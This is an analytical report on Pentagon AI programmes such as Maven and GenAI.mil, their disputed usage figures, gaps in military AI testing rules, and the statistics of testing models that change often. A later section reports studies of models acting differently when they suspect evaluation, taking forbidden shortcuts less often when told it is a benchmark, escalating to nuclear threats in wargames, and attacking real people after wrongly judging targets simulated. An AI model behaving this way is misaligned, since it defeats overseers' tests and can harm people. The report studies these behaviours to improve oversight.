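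Stanley said in September that the department was also expanding Maven beyond intelligence and targeting to logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgeting. The war had shown that planners needed a better 90-day picture of the munitions they had left. Stanley said the department was "really good" at tactical uses but not yet at connecting its supply data, so some of Maven's newest functions are its least developed. This expansion makes the user count a poor measure of how widely AI is used in targeting, because the count includes supply officers checking fuel stocks as well as analysts confirming targets.

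### When Maven became a formal programme

Two parts of Maven received formal designations at different times. In 2022 the department split the work between the CDAO and NGA, which analyses satellite imagery. NGA produced the computer-vision models, and its part became a programme of record in 2023, with its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. The Maven Smart System, the platform that commanders use, did not yet have that status, and the CDAO paid for its licences.

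On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Smart System a programme of record by the end of September and put the CDAO in charge of it. The CDAO's parent directorate also took over the system's security authorization from NGA. The department does not appear to have announced whether it met the deadline.

Maven's new status as a formal programme means the services must take responsibility for training and maintenance, Probasco explained in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). (CJADC2 is the department's plan to connect its sensors, weapons and commanders.) Before the change, Maven had no formalized training and too little computing power, even though it was already supporting a war. Probasco also thinks Maven would have grown more slowly if it had become a formal programme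 earlier. The looser arrangement let developers and soldiers change the software quickly, but it left nobody responsible for teaching thousands of newcomers to use it.

Feinberg wrote that the change would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards". In the same memo, he told Michael's directorate to adjust the timeline for any task that would hurt delivery to military users. That protects commanders from losing a tool during a war, but it means delivery comes before testing if the two conflict. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that a programme assembled so quickly probably had security flaws.

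By August the programme had a director, Army Colonel Molly Solsbury. Her official biography, CDAO's *Colonel Melissa Solsbury*, describes her job as supporting the services' experiments and the "seamless expansion and integration" of Maven. Criticism at the time of her appointment concerned the rollout, not the software's accuracy. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026), unnamed sources said the department had disclosed little to show that Maven was moving beyond fragmented deployments. The sources may not have used Maven themselves, but a Pentagon official, when asked, would not say whether every command had access to the latest tools. A command can have Maven accounts but use an older version or have only some of its data connected.

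### GenAI.mil and its disputed user count

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Staff can chat with the model, ask questions about uploaded files, run longer research tasks and build agents for particular jobs. The department put ChatGPT through months of security testing before adding it in August 2026, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

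Michael said in June that the department had only 80,000 AI users in December and that 1.5 million people now used AI "every day". Both figures are open to question. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that Mazol later gave the 80,000 figure for January 2025, the start of the second Trump administration, when staff relied on models built in-house. So the increase may have taken six months or seventeen.

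The claim that 1.5 million people were using the portal every day is much harder to believe. By late May, 1.3 million users had entered more than 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 44 prompts per user since the launch, or roughly 350,000 a day across the department. Even with rapid growth, daily use could hardly have reached 1.5 million people three weeks later. The figure is more likely the number who had tried the portal. Later in June, the CDAO wrote that over 1.6 million personnel "have used" GenAI.mil.

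Mazol said in September that about 1.7 million people had used the portal, and that around half a million of them used generative AI "pretty much every day". That is about one in six people in a workforce of 3 million, which is a lot for a service less than a year old.

*GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) gave nearly the same total on 2 July, as did Fortune (2026) on 1 September. Growth may have slowed over the summer, or officials may have kept quoting an old number. Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a much higher figure. A week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the portal, so either Mazol's total was out of date or the officials were counting different things.

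Some use of GenAI.mil reflects pressure from above. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said in April that staff were "pressurized to use it" after the department lost many people through a resignation programme. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) quotes Glassman as saying that staff had built 100,000 agents within two weeks. By late June the CDAO counted hundreds of thousands. Neither figure shows how many are still in use. Training has grown more slowly. Michael said in June that 50,000 people had signed up for it, about one for every 30 users, and that there was a waiting list.

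Asked about mistakes, Michael compared GenAI.mil to a web browser, which staff can also misuse despite rules against it. That comparison is fair for misuse, but rules about what staff may type do not stop a model from inventing facts. Michael also said the figures concerned "the average employee" and not "the warfighters in Central Command", so they are evidence of how quickly office staff take up a chatbot, but not of much about AI in combat. Mazol said the department will also put frontier models on its secret and top secret networks, which may make the distinction between office and combat use less clear.

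### What the tools have saved

Officials and researchers have reported large gains from both platforms, but with little measurement behind them.

| Reported gain | Who reported it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 | Probasco | Interviews and one observed exercise |
| Satellite images arrive with targets marked in minutes, not hours | Stanley, in Defense One | Official's statement |
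| Computer vision makes targeting ten times faster, and language models add a fivefold gain | Unnamed NGA official, cited by CSIS | Official's estimate |
| A report to Congress takes 5 hours of staff time, not 200 | Michael, in DefenseScoop | Example given at a public event |
| Many tasks take days, not months | CDAO | General statement, without timings |

The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 comes from Probasco's 2024 Georgetown University case study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In its Scarlet Dragon exercises, the corps practised everything from finding a target to firing at it. Probasco found that the corps's small cell could match the performance of the targeting cell in Operation Iraqi Freedom, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended one development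 exercise.

This study described how the corps built the software and was not a controlled trial of its effects. The Iraq cell worked in a real war, and Probasco gives no error rate for either group. Some of the labour may also have moved elsewhere, since at least 21 companies helped develop the system and their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises. But these reasons cannot fully explain a hundredfold difference in staff, so Maven very probably lets far fewer people handle the same number of targets.

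Army leaders also hoped that units would reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. This was only a goal in 2024, though people sometimes cite it as something Maven has achieved. To meet it, a cell of 20 people, each deciding alone and working without a break, would have to average 72 seconds per decision.

The corps' experience gives some reason to trust users' judgement. Many soldiers were sceptical at first, and they later switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had fallen. They had practised with the system repeatedly and could talk to its developers. Users given one of the 50,000 accounts added between January and September 2026 may have had neither advantage. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the gains it cites are in speed and staffing. Supporting the claim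 would require a count of wrong identifications with and without Maven.

For office work, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Glassman said that a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil to write a report for Congress that, in the team's own judgment, was its best in five years. Glassman also said there might never be "cold, hard metrics" for the efficiency gains, just as it is hard to measure what Microsoft Word saved over typewriters. That is reasonable for the department as a whole, but the department could easily time a sample of reports and have someone check them for errors.

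*The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026) notes that the quality of the work is still unproven. The department owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. If AI saved 195 hours on each, it would save about 273,000 hours in total, or a year's work for roughly 140 full-time staff. Congress uses these reports to oversee the department, so time saved on drafting is worth little if a report contains a false figure.

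## What the test rules require and which AI they leave out

The Department of Defense's main rules for testing AI date from December 2024, a year before GenAI.mil opened. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how the services' test agencies must run operational tests on systems that contain AI. It supplements *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the general instruction on operational testing.

Suppose the Army buys a model that searches satellite images for mobile missile launchers, much as Maven's computer-vision models search for targets. Its developers used supervised learning, training it on images in which people had already labelled the launchers. The manual concentrates on supervised learning because the test procedures for it are the most mature.

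### The data plan and the four datasets

The programme first needs a data plan that records where the images came from, how staff prepared them, what their limitations are and how the programme will keep them up to date. The plan must also describe the conditions in the training images and those in which forces expect to use the model. Comparing the two can expose a problem before testing. If nearly every training image shows a desert in summer and the Army wants to use the model in northern Europe in winter, the developers need more images of northern European winters.

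The manual then divides the data into four sets.

| Dataset | Use | Who has access | Contents in the launcher example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns from it | Developers and testers | Labelled images of launchers and of empty ground |
| Validation | Developers check the model's learning and adjust its settings | Developers and testers | More images from the same collection |
| Test | Developers and testers measure the finished model | Developers and testers | Further images, possibly from the same collection |
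| Independent test | Testers measure performance in realistic conditions | Testers only | New places and weather, camouflage, some faulty images |

Testers withhold the independent set because developers usually build many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best. If they choose based on scores from images they already have, they gradually fit the model to the quirks of those images, even if nobody means to cheat. Suppose the launchers in the shared sets usually stand next to a support truck. A model that has learned to find trucks instead of launchers will score well on those sets but badly on withheld images of launchers standing alone. It would also do badly against such launchers in a war.

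The rule has some gaps. The independent set must have no "common instance" with the other three sets, but two photographs of the same launcher taken a minute apart are arguably different instances. A careless tester could therefore follow the rule and still reuse much of what the developers saw. The manual also allows synthetic images in the independent set. These help when real pictures of enemy launchers are scarce, but a synthetic image of one may lack the dirt, damage and improvised netting that make real launchers hard to recognize.

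### How a good detector can produce mostly false alarms

A programme's test strategy must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all the model's answers that are correct. The other two measure different kinds of error:

- Precision is the share of the model's alerts that are correct. It falls when the model raises false alarms.
- Recall is the share of the real launchers that the model finds. It falls when the model misses them.

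Suppose a headquarters divides a day's satellite images into 100,000 tiles, of which 100 contain a launcher. A model finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the empty tiles.

| | Launcher in the tile | No launcher in the tile |
|---|---|---|
| Model raises an alert | 95 | 999 |
| Model raises no alert | 5 | 98,901 |

Recall is 95% and accuracy is 99%, but only 95 of the model's 1,094 alerts are correct, so precision is 8.7%. There are 999 empty tiles for every tile with a launcher, so even a small error rate on empty tiles produces far more false alerts than there are launchers to find. Accuracy does not reveal this problem, because even a program that never raised an alert would be 99.9% accurate.

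In general, if *p* is the share of tiles with a launcher, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of empty tiles that trigger a false alarm, then

precision = (*p* × *r*) / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

For half of the alerts to be real in this example, *f* would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

The same model has much higher precision on a test set in which half the tiles contain launchers. With 500 tiles of each kind, it would find 475 launchers and raise five false alarms, for a precision of 99%. This example shows why the manual's requirement that the independent set be "operationally representative" matters. Testers should either make launchers about as rare in the test set as they will be in analysts' work or correct the precision figure for the difference.

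Whether a precision of 8.7% is good enough depends on how people use the alerts. At 30 seconds each, an analyst could check all 1,094 alerts in about nine hours, while checking every tile would take more than 800 hours. The model is therefore very useful for searching, but its alerts would be dangerous as a target list if an officer assumed that most of them were real.

Developers can also make the model more cautious about raising alerts. If a stricter setting produced 70 correct alerts and 100 false alarms, precision would rise to 41%, but the model would miss 30 launchers instead of five. The manual sets no minimum scores and leaves them to each programme, which is sensible because the right balance differs between missions. But a programme can therefore comply with the manual while choosing scores that are easy to meet.

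### Testing the model, the system and its users

Tests of the model alone are optional, since the manual lists what they "may include". Testers might retrain the launcher model several times on the same images, because randomness in training can produce a different model each time. They might also alter images to see whether an enemy could fool the model.

The rules require testing the model inside the complete system. A model that works well on the developers' computers may do worse after engineers compress it to run on a smaller machine at a field headquarters, so testers must consider the effects of compression. Another component might convert coordinates wrongly and place a correctly identified launcher on a neighbouring farm. Testers must also evaluate the consequences of errors, which in this case range from an unexpected missile attack to a strike on a lorry.

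A machine-learning model that does well in a handful of test conditions may still fail in the conditions between them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) contrasts machine learning with aircraft, whose behaviour mostly changes smoothly with speed and altitude. Testers can therefore try an aircraft at several speeds and estimate how it will behave at the speeds in between. A machine-learning model may respond very differently to a tiny change in its input, and it may fail in ordinary conditions as well as extreme ones. For example, it could find a launcher in images taken at 10 a.m. and noon but miss it at 11. The guidebook advises testers to measure worst-case performance separately, by searching for inputs that make the model fail.

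The manual also requires tests with the people who will use the system. Testers must assess whether users can predict and interpret its behaviour, whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected, and whether their instructions are adequate. For the launcher model, testers could put known false alarms into the analysts' queue and count how many they reject. The result would depend heavily on the time allowed, because an analyst with nine hours to check 1,094 alerts will probably reject more false ones than an analyst with one hour. Testers must measure response time and workload, but the manual does not specify a pace for the work. The main safeguard against an unrealistically slow test is the general instruction's requirement for realistic conditions.

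### Monitoring after fielding

Testing continues after users receive the system. The programme manager must decide in advance what will trigger new tests, and the test agencies must support monitoring, for example through automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version. They must also make it possible to promptly detect data drift, which is a change in the data reaching a model, perhaps because an enemy adopts new camouflage or a satellite gets a new camera.

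A new camera is fairly easy to spot because it alters every image. A sudden fall in launcher detections is harder to interpret, because the launchers may have left or the model may have stopped recognizing them. To find out, somebody has to check a sample of the tiles in which the model found nothing. The manual does not say how often to do this, so a busy programme could satisfy the rule with a monitoring plan that requires very little checking.

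### The exclusion of generative AI and reinforcement learning

Paragraph 1.1.b of the manual excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI". The operational test office promised to update the manual once test procedures for these types matured.

Reinforcement learning trains a model through trial and error, rewarding sequences of actions that achieve a goal. The guidebook lists automated defensive weapons and electronic warfare among the technique's applications. One risk is "reward hacking", in which the model earns the reward without doing what its developers intended.

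The manual covers Maven's computer-vision models but not its language models or the models on GenAI.mil. It also would not cover the Agent Network project's AI agents if they rely on language models, as most current agents do.

There were good reasons for caution in 2024. A summary of an enemy commander's intentions is harder to grade than a judgment about whether a tile contains a launcher, because many different summaries are acceptable and many others are subtly wrong. Testers also can't be sure that their test material is new to a model unless they know what it was trained on, and frontier AI companies disclose little about their training data. The guidebook adds that people use generative models for tasks different from the ones they were trained for. Testers therefore have to find out which tasks a model can do reliably, as well as how well it does each one. In February 2025 the guidebook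 described this kind of testing as "still in its infancy".

But these difficulties do not justify leaving out every requirement. Testers could give a summarizing tool 200 intelligence reports whose facts they know, and count the facts it invents or omits. They could then insert false statements into some summaries and see whether analysts notice. Both tests apply principles already in the manual, which calls for withheld data and realistic trials with users. The manual also requires test plans to account for hallucinations, meaning generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

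Instruction 5000.98 has no exclusion for generative AI, so its operational testing rules still apply to any generative system that the department buys through its acquisition system. The exclusion removes only the AI-specific requirements, including the withheld dataset, the model metrics and the plan for detecting drift. A test agency can still do all of this, but it will find it harder to get time and money from a programme manager for tests that no rule requires.

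The promised update does not appear to have arrived. In July 2026 the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official register of department rules, still listed the manual without amendments, and in September the department listed Instruction 5000.98 as unamended too. The department did approve another test manual in February 2026, when Under Secretary Emil Michael signed off on the Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), which covers cyber testing during development. GAO has made 13 recommendations for revising the department's test policies. The department agreed fully with seven, agreed partly with five, and rejected one.

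### What covers generative AI instead

The closest substitutes for the manual are advisory. The Department of Defense presents the 2025 guidebook for developmental testing as guidance that will need updating as the technology advances. The guidebook briefly introduces generative AI but leaves the emerging problems of testing it to future editions. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* listed no later edition in June 2026. The guidebook also refers to a forthcoming instruction on developmental testing, which would be binding. In September 2026 the official register still listed only the general testing instruction from 2020.

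The CDAO's test strategy frameworks are also advice. The guidebook summarizes their four focus areas and recommends actions for a test strategy, including ways to assess how people and AI work together. A team testing a language model could use many of these ideas but is not required to.

The CDAO's generative AI toolkit covers these models directly, but it too is only guidance. The office's general Responsible AI toolkit has slightly more force, because the manual requires testers to evaluate AI against the department's ethical principles and refers them to that toolkit for details. The manual does not apply to generative AI, so neither the requirement nor the referral covers those models.

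Individual services have some firmer rules. Executive Gov (2024) reported that an Army policy requires developers of generative AI to document their training data sources, test software in controlled environments and obtain authorization to operate on the department's network. The policy also encourages commands to weigh the risks and benefits of these tools instead of banning them. The requirements are a useful minimum, but a controlled environment is very different from a wartime headquarters.

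### Which duties the department can waive

| Rule | Does it cover generative AI? | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing laws | Yes, in programmes large enough to qualify | Statute |
| Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act | Yes | Statute, with assessments due by January 2028 |
| Instruction 5000.98 | Yes, but without AI-specific procedures | Department rule |
| Manual 5000.101 | No | Department rule |
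| 2025 guidebook | Briefly, with more promised | Advice |
| CDAO test frameworks | They offer general methods for testing AI | Advice |
| CDAO generative AI toolkit | Yes | Advice |

Instruction 5000.98 is based partly on statutes that establish the operational test office and require tests of major programmes. The department cannot waive these laws unless they allow it, but they are poorly suited to software. The law bars full production until operational testing is complete, which works for aircraft because they leave a factory one at a time. A platform like Maven has no comparable production stage, and the department can give thousands more people access to it by opening accounts.

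The manual and most of the detail in the instruction are the department's own rules, so the Barrier Removal Board can waive them. For programmes on the oversight list, the operational test office must approve any exception to the manual. The manual names nobody to approve exceptions for other systems.

The department can also change its rules permanently. Under the Department of War's *DoW Instruction 5025.01* (2026), the office responsible for a rule can revise or cancel it after consulting other offices. The Secretary can also set policy by memorandum outside that process, which can leave two policies in conflict. The unamended manual still requires testers to evaluate whether AI is "equitable", which it defines as fair and unbiased, although Hegseth declared in January that the days of "equitable AI" were over. The conflict matters little for software that detects launchers, but an equity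 test of software that flags people as suspects could show whether it wrongly flags members of one community more often than others.

Congress has started to add duties that the department cannot waive. The annual defence act of December 2025 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, 2025) requires a team led by the CDAO to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures and security requirements, and the law does not exempt generative AI. The department must finish the framework by 1 June 2027 and use it to assess every "major" AI system by 1 January 2028.

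To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users a year and meet other conditions. Maven and GenAI.mil far exceed that number and very likely qualify. A targeting tool with 200 specialist users would be exempt from the compulsory assessment, even if its errors could kill people. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. They also criticize Congress for leaving important terms undefined and for allowing so much time when companies release new frontier models several times a year. They consider it understandable that Congress set no performance thresholds, because fixed standards could quickly become outdated. The law's strength therefore depends largely on what the CDAO writes, and that office is also responsible for promoting adoption.

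Other parts of the act add narrower duties. Section 1512 requires a security policy for AI, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). Lawfare describes another provision that directs the intelligence agencies to set risk-based testing standards for common uses of AI. That provision could affect Maven because the NGA, one of those agencies, produced Maven's computer-vision models.

Further proposals were before Congress in 2026. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which could reveal faults that testers missed. It would also create a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

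## Testing a model that is replaced every month

Even with complete rules for testing generative AI, a model may be out of date before testers have finished with it. If each of the department's eight suppliers releases two models a year, a new one will arrive more than once a month on average, though Hegseth's 30-day rule does not force the department to switch models every month.

### Why one test is not enough

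A launcher detector does the same task on every image, so testers can measure it with one set of labelled pictures. A language model at a headquarters might summarize an intercepted message, draft an order and compare three plans in one day, and testers can learn little from its score on summaries about how well it compares plans.

Kane and Chaudhry illustrate the problem with HalluLens, a benchmark from April 2025 that measures how often models invent facts. Frontier models of the time did so on roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions, and on up to 94% of questions about things that do not exist. Companies have since replaced those models, so the figures don't measure how often current ones err. They are still a reason not to assume that a score for one model or task applies to another.

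A language model's output is usually partly random, so an officer who asks the same question twice may get two different recommendations. The answer also depends on the question's wording and on whatever the surrounding system adds to it, such as standing instructions or database search results. An engineer who connects a new database to Maven could change the answers without touching the model. The supplier can change the model itself, and an update that raises its average score can still make it worse at a particular task.

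Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* that approval of an AI system should depend on continuing work to maintain it, with new checks at set intervals or after particular events. Five of the seven authors worked at the CDAO, so this advice came from inside the department.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose testers give a model *n* independent tasks and find no serious error. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that would make a clean run only 5% likely:

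(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Three hundred trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%. The true rate may be much lower, but the trials cannot establish that. One failure in *n* trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, so testers then need roughly 475 trials in total to claim a rate below 1%.

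| Claim about the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Expert time at 15 minutes per trial | Errors in 13,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 | 75 hours | 130 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 750 hours | 13 |
| Below 0.01% | 30,000 | 7,500 hours | 1.3 |

Kane and Chaudhry, using Pentagon data, report 13,000 strikes in 38 days of war with Iran. That number is only an illustration here, since one strike may draw on many model outputs or none, and a reviewer may catch a mistake. If a model were used 13,000 times in 38 days and failed 1% of the time, it would make more than three errors a day. The department could expect less than one error in the whole campaign only if the failure rate were below 1 in 13,000, and showing that would take about 39,000 trials without a failure.

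Running 3,000 trials in 30 days means running 100 every day. If each trial takes 15 minutes to grade, grading them all would take about five people a month, and an expert would need much longer to grade a long plan. That is the work for one model doing one task. If all eight suppliers updated their models in the same month, and the department used each model for ten tasks, grading would take about 400 people. Results from the previous version are still useful because an update may change a model only slightly, but it is hard for anyone outside the company to know how much it has changed.

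Repeating the test for each new model also makes it weaker. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without an error. If the department tested twelve such models in a year, the chance that at least one passed would be about 45%. The same standard also rejects good models. A model that fails 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, would have a 78% chance of making at least one error in 300 trials. Officials who complain that testing blocks useful tools are therefore partly right, but the remedy is to run more trials, so that a model can make a few errors and still pass.

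### Why similar trials count for less

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent. Testers can produce 3,000 trials cheaply by writing 100 scenarios and rewording each one 30 times, but a model that handles one version of a scenario correctly will probably handle the others too. Statisticians have a rough correction for this:

effective trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

*m* is the number of trials per scenario, and *ρ* measures how strongly results from the same scenario resemble each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With *m* = 30 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 3,000 trials provide about as much information as 194 independent trials, so a run with no failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Testers can't estimate *ρ* from such a run, because every result is the same, so they have to take it from earlier models that did fail.

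Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* because their 380,560 answers came from only 151 scenarios. They averaged the answers within each scenario before comparing models, so that thousands of near-repeats were not counted as independent evidence. Two specialists with doctorates in international relations wrote the scenarios, and other people checked each one. Writing and checking 3,000 separate scenarios would take about twenty times as much work.

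### What studies of crisis decisions have found

Jensen and colleagues also summarize early research on how language models handle a military crisis. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had models play invented nations in wargames. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues found that models in a US–China wargame could be more aggressive than national security experts. Shrivastava and colleagues got different decisions by rewording a prompt or running the same one again.

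The models in those studies are now obsolete, but in August 2026 Jensen's team, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, reported that newer models were still unstable. The team asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios. In 76 of these, the models had to choose how far to escalate, with options ranging from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. Each model answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order.

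| Model | Escalation prompts with the same answer in all five runs | Escalation prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| All eight models | 43% | 24% |

The nuclear answers were nearly always threats. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its escalation answers. But an officer who asks GPT-5.2 only once would not see that, on about a fifth of these prompts, another run would have switched between nuclear and conventional options. The researchers ran the models at a setting that preserves randomness. A less random setting would probably make the answers more repeatable, but not necessarily better. Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often.

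The country named in the prompt affected the answers more than the wording did. Across all models, 31% of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons when the prompt named North Korea as the country to advise, compared with 10% when it named the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real doctrine. When the prompt named China, a quarter of the answers in one sample cited its no-first-use policy. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the share of nuclear recommendations for three models, by 4.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and by as much as 8.3 for DeepSeek. A staff officer who describes the same crisis in more desperate terms could therefore get a more dangerous recommendation.

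This study measures how much answers vary, not how often they are wrong. The researchers set no correct answers, because experts disagree about such crises. The 3/*n* rule therefore can't be used here, since it requires a definition of failure. The researchers also had no human answers for comparison, and human staff might vary just as much. The multiple-choice format also excluded some realistic advice. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers, usually to combine options or attach conditions to them.

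A related study, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), extends crisis simulations from escalation to legal risk, moral harm and regional bias. Summarizing intelligence and drafting supply plans are different tasks again, and Jensen's results are a reason not to assume that a model's behavior on one task predicts its behavior on another. Gemini and a Chinese model, GLM, both declined to cooperate on arms control about 70% of the time, but only GLM was among the most forceful in the escalation scenarios. The team recommends testing the complete systems that intelligence analysts and wargame staff use, with their actual instructions, documents and tools.

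Research of this kind also tends to lag behind new models. The August study tested GPT-5.2, but a study published the following month used two versions of GPT-5.6.

### Models that recognize a test

In that September study, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The prompts varied five factors, including the probability of success and the number of civilian victims. Half of the prompts began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". That sentence cut the average score from 20.72 to 7.29, and every model's average fell.

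The sentence also changed which facts mattered. The probability of success had the largest effect on the score for 17 of the models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 once it was added. This happened mainly because success and public support at home lost influence, and Chupilkin found no clear overall increase in the relative weight of civilian harm. A tester who looked only at the lower scores would have missed this change in the models' priorities. The low scores also do not show that the models are safe for military use, because the scenarios were simple and had no operational detail.

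Real testers would not identify themselves so openly, but newer models often suspect a test without a hint. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

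A model that suspects it is being tested does not always act differently. Anthropic estimated that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for giving little or no indication of how the choices changed.

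A small experiment on a related model suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that telling Claude Fable 5.2 that a task was part of a benchmark cut the share of runs in which it took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%. The same statement had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task, and peralice calls the result tentative. If the result holds up, a single update can change both how well a model performs and how far testers can trust their method.

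Models do not always behave better when they know they are being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling the models that a task was a test made no significant difference, but telling them the test's true purpose or a false one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions. Testers therefore cannot correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount. Even specialists with full access to the results can disagree about its effect. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether better training or test awareness explains why newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5.

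The opposite mistake, taking a real situation for a test, could be more dangerous at a headquarters. During an AISI cyber test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Military staff use Maven for both exercises and operations, so a model could plausibly mistake a real operation for an exercise.

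Therefore, 3,000 trials without a failure put an upper bound on the failure rate only under test conditions. Testers can bring those conditions closer to real use by replaying real past work with nothing to mark it as a test. They can also run the same cases with and without signs of a test and report the difference in results, as Chupilkin recommends. The problem is probably smaller for narrow jobs, such as copying coordinates from a report, where a model has less opportunity to behave better because it is being tested.

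### Ways to keep pace

The idea of continuous testing predates the 30-day rule. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) recommended moving beyond tests tied to acquisition. The board, which advises the Secretary, also wanted to use training and operations as sources of test evidence, because the military learns much about a system only after formal testing ends.

Sorting uses by risk would probably save the most effort. Kapusta and colleagues propose judging whether the remaining risks are acceptable for a particular mission, since no system is free of risk. A tool that drafts routine letters might need fewer than 300 trials, while one that helps to nominate targets might need thousands for each new version. Sorting requires little beyond officials' time. But people move work between tools. If an analyst pastes a GenAI.mil summary into a target file, software that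 passed a light test is now helping to choose what to attack. An office under pressure to deploy quickly also has a reason to classify a use as low risk.

Automated regression tests would help with frequent updates. Software engineers use these to rerun the same checks after every change and see whether anything that used to work has broken. Most of the work comes at the start, when experts write the cases and agree on acceptable answers. After that, a computer can run thousands of cases overnight, and a second model can grade the written answers if people check a sample of the grades. Small declines are still hard to detect. Testers need about 2,300 independent cases for each version to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%. The tests also miss kinds of failure nobody thought to include, and if the questions leak to suppliers, scores can rise without the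 model getting better.

Testers can instead run the new model on live work alongside the old process. The model receives the same material as the staff, who keep using their existing tools while testers compare the results. At 100 cases a day, this yields 3,000 cases in a month, with fewer signs that would reveal a test. The department would have to pay for two systems and wait a month for the improvement. If the results differed in 5% of cases, someone would also have to investigate 150 disagreements. The comparison misses errors that both processes make, and it can't show whether staff would trust the new model too much once they relied on it. A trial during a quiet month also provides little evidence of how the model would perform in a war.

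After deployment, the department can monitor a model and return to the previous version if something goes wrong. Manual 5000.101 requires support for this but excludes generative AI. If reviewers check a random 5% of outputs and recognize every error they see, the first error they find will, on average, be the twentieth to occur. Rollback cannot undo a strike that has already happened, and it works only if the supplier keeps the old version available and the connected software still works with it.

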